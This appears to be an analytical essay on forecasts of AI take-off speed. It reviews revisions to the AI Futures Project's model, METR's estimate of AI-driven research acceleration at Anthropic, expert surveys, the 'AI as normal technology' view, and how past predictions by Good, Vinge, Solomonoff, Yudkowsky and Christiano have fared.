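In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with a three-stage model, in which AI first automates coding, then acquires the research taste to choose good experiments, and finally improves itself without human researchers. With Lifland's settings, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

The forecast moved mostly because the team corrected its model, not because AI had progressed more slowly. Only about one of those five years came from changes to the estimated inputs. Two came from assuming that early AI systems speed up research less, after the team found that the old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a programming error. The other two came from slower growth in chips and staff and from counting the chips that experiments need.

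The forecast take-off also became slower. In the median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before if research taste were the only thing improving. The doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations. Lifland used judgement to adjust the results and gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so in under three years.

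By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had three ways of forecasting when coding would be automated, based on time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. For the third method, Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making coding twice as fast, a gain of 100% over normal speed, and that this gain doubled every five months. He thought it would have to reach 1,900%, or 20 times normal speed, for a company to do without human programmers. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The team found it encouraging that the three methods gave similar dates, though they admitted they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that fitted their existing views.

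METR then published its report on Anthropic. If progress there is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

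They tried several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use Anthropic's recent progress as an input. OpenAI's measured progress was slower and would point to later dates. They got the earliest date from the December model by discarding every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. That date therefore relies on the few simulations that did match, from a model that had just been badly wrong for reasons they couldn't firmly establish.

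Several other forecasters moved in the same direction within days. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, expects it by 2030 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Paul Christiano, long associated with slow take-off, also predicted very rapid progress very soon.

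In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports Christiano's change of view but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also asks why the report surprised anyone, since the companies had been saying similar things for months. Before the report, METR staff hadn't expected a large acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

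### Sooner is not the same as faster

Evidence that AI will soon automate research doesn't necessarily show that progress will explode afterwards. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards earlier automation but only moderately towards an explosion.

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings suggest that the first link is much stronger than he had thought. The second is less clear, because a twofold speed-up without a shortage of chips rules out only the most extreme bottlenecks. In an earlier version of the note, he wrote that milder bottlenecks could still appear later and that an explosion was "far from inevitable". The third link looks slightly stronger, since some recent progress came from methods that were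 more productive than expected.

His argument also poses a problem for sceptics. If AI labour didn't cause the recent acceleration, something else made research more productive, which strengthens the third link. That would help a future explosion too, unless the new methods are nearly exhausted.

Six weeks before METR's report, Ramez Naam reached a much lower estimate of the loop's strength in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He calculated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and says he could be wrong, as forecasters who underestimated AI have been.

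In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives odds for how long a different interval will last, from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields. The table compares his figures with the others.

| Forecast | Start | End | Under a year | Longer period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% of cognitive tasks | 25% | 50% under 3 years |
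| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 50% | |
| Lifland, December 2025 | All coding automated | Superintelligence | 30% | 60% under 3 years |
| Alexander | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Smarter than geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% | 50% under 4 years |

Three of the four forecasts put the chance of a take-off shorter than a year at 25% or 30%. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since Davidson's take-off ends roughly where Alexander's starts. Someone who accepted both medians would expect the two periods together to last about seven years.

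### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish new AI methods from the products built on them and from the spread of those products through the economy. A breakthrough in methods can happen suddenly, but companies then have to make it reliable, and people have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors at first because they put one large motor where the steam engine had been. The larger gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

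Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence on its own gives a system much power, and they expect people to spend more of their time supervising AI. They use "normal" to describe how technologies spread, not to suggest that the effects will be small.

Part of their argument fits even Davidson's forecast. He expected AI to become able to do all cognitive tasks in about three years, but thought its use would take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to over 95%. Old habits, worried workers and justified caution would slow adoption. The main disagreement is about AI companies, where Davidson expected adoption to keep up with ability because regulations are lighter and the companies have strong reasons to automate.

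Anthropic's records support him on programming, where AI went from writing very little of the code to writing most of it in 16 months. The use of AI to choose and judge experiments may spread more slowly. But arguments that hospitals or government will change slowly don't show that AI research will too. Alexander also objects that regulation delayed Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, by only about five years, and he thinks success in less regulated jobs will persuade governments to allow AI in others.

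### What surveys of experts have found

AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The full 2022 survey had 738 respondents, and 54% of those who answered this question thought the argument had at least an "about even chance" of being broadly correct, compared with 51% in 2016. A majority agreed again in 2023, when the survey had 2,778 respondents.

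They were less confident when asked about superintelligence. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of human-level AI. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 10% chance of this happening within two years. These questions assume that human-level AI already exists, so they measure how fast respondents expect take-off to be, not when they expect it to start.

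The forecasts in these surveys depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In 2023 the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the automation of every occupation it was 2116. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording. The AI Futures Project notes that researchers also gave very different forecasts depending on whether the question fixed a year and asked for a probability or fixed the probability and asked for a year. In both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, about one in six of those invited responded, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to do so.

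Two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed smaller, selected groups. In one, a 2025 pilot with METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, was 8%. A year later, METR estimated a twofold acceleration at Anthropic and considered a threefold one plausible.

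The institute described three possible levels of progress by 2030 to its larger panel of more than 300 experts, and asked them what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best description. On average, the experts expected 23% to choose the rapid one, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. This is only an indirect probability, because each forecaster also has to guess how the other panellists will interpret events.

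Interviews give a clearer picture of why experts disagree. Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would progress from an assistant to an independent developer, but disagreed about what would follow. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, who see more of the evidence but also have more money and status at stake.

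Chan and colleagues brought people from both sides together in one article. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They agree that "preliminary evidence suggests" an intelligence explosion driven by software is possible, but describe the evidence as mixed and sometimes indirect. They go further on diminishing returns, saying the evidence suggests these would not prevent an explosion. They give no probability for the explosion as a whole, which probably made it easier for so many people to sign.

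The forecasting site Metaculus has a question based on Christiano's test: will world output double over four years before it first doubles within one year? People answering it have to use the same definition of slow take-off. But nobody can settle the question until very late in the take-off, so forecasters will get little feedback while the answer would still be useful.

Surveys can show whether specialists take an idea seriously and how their opinions change. They are much weaker evidence of take-off speed, because expertise in training neural networks doesn't include experience of automated research, and nobody has a track record of predicting take-offs. A change in the average may also reflect one widely read report, as happened among forecasters in November.

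### How old predictions have done

Good wrongly guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. Vinge made two predictions in the same essay. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* notes that those years have passed. His wider window, from 2005 to 2030, is still open, but because it spans 25 years, success would be better evidence of his general sense of the timescale than of the routes he imagined.

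Solomonoff's infinity would arrive in about 2036 with the spending used in the earlier example, but parts of his reasoning can already be checked. He expected hardware as powerful as a brain to cost about $10,000 by 2025. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith has estimated that $10^{15}$ operations a second are probably enough to match the brain, and a chip with about that speed cost around $30,000 in 2025. If Carlsmith is right, Solomonoff's price was close, within a factor of about three.

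An annual budget of $100 billion in 2025 would make Solomonoff's $R$ equal to 1,000, and his equations would then reach infinity in two months. This didn't happen, because he assumed that machines could already do a scientist's work. Hardware became cheap enough, and money far more plentiful than he imagined, before anyone had software that could do that work.

The AI Futures Project credits Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg with a surprisingly good forecasting record. Kurzweil and Legg predicted around 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. But that date hasn't come yet, and Moravec first predicted 2010 and later changed his forecast to 2040.

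Kokotajlo has a better record on details. In 2021 he wrote a forecast of the years to 2026 that Alexander considers basically reasonable, although AI mastered the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he predicted and the expected wave of AI propaganda didn't appear. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) initially found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A critic in the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that much of this score came from benchmarks and data centres. AI's effect on the speed of research, which matters most for take-off, was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted. By November the same team thought this effect was five months ahead of the scenario. If METR is right, either the effect grew extremely fast or the earlier estimate was much too low.

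The argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano has produced few clear tests. In 2022 they published their probabilities that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence about an entire theory of progress.

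The general path of AI progress so far fits the smooth progress Christiano described in 2018 better than the jump Yudkowsky described in 2008. AI became useful and attracted enormous investment long before it could do research alone, and several companies stayed close to one another in capability. Large training runs also mattered much more than a small team's insight into the right architecture.

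However, AI may improve gradually and still produce what Christiano's test counts as a fast take-off. World output was growing at about 3% a year in 2025 and 2026. Suppose it first doubles within a single year in 2029. For the take-off to count as slow, output would have to have doubled over the previous four years, which would require growth of about 37% in both 2027 and 2028.

Defenders of the sudden jump reply that it was predicted only for after AI could do AI research, so smooth progress before then can't refute it. This is partly fair, because Yudkowsky's argument depended on an AI using each improvement to find the next, which the systems of 2020 couldn't do. But he expected only a narrow range between an AI that needs outside help and one that takes off, and several generations of models have already fallen within it. A doubling of Anthropic's pace over a year, if it is real, looks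 more like a feedback loop gradually strengthening than one suddenly switching on. The prediction that a jump will come once people are no longer needed remains untested, because no company has reached that point.
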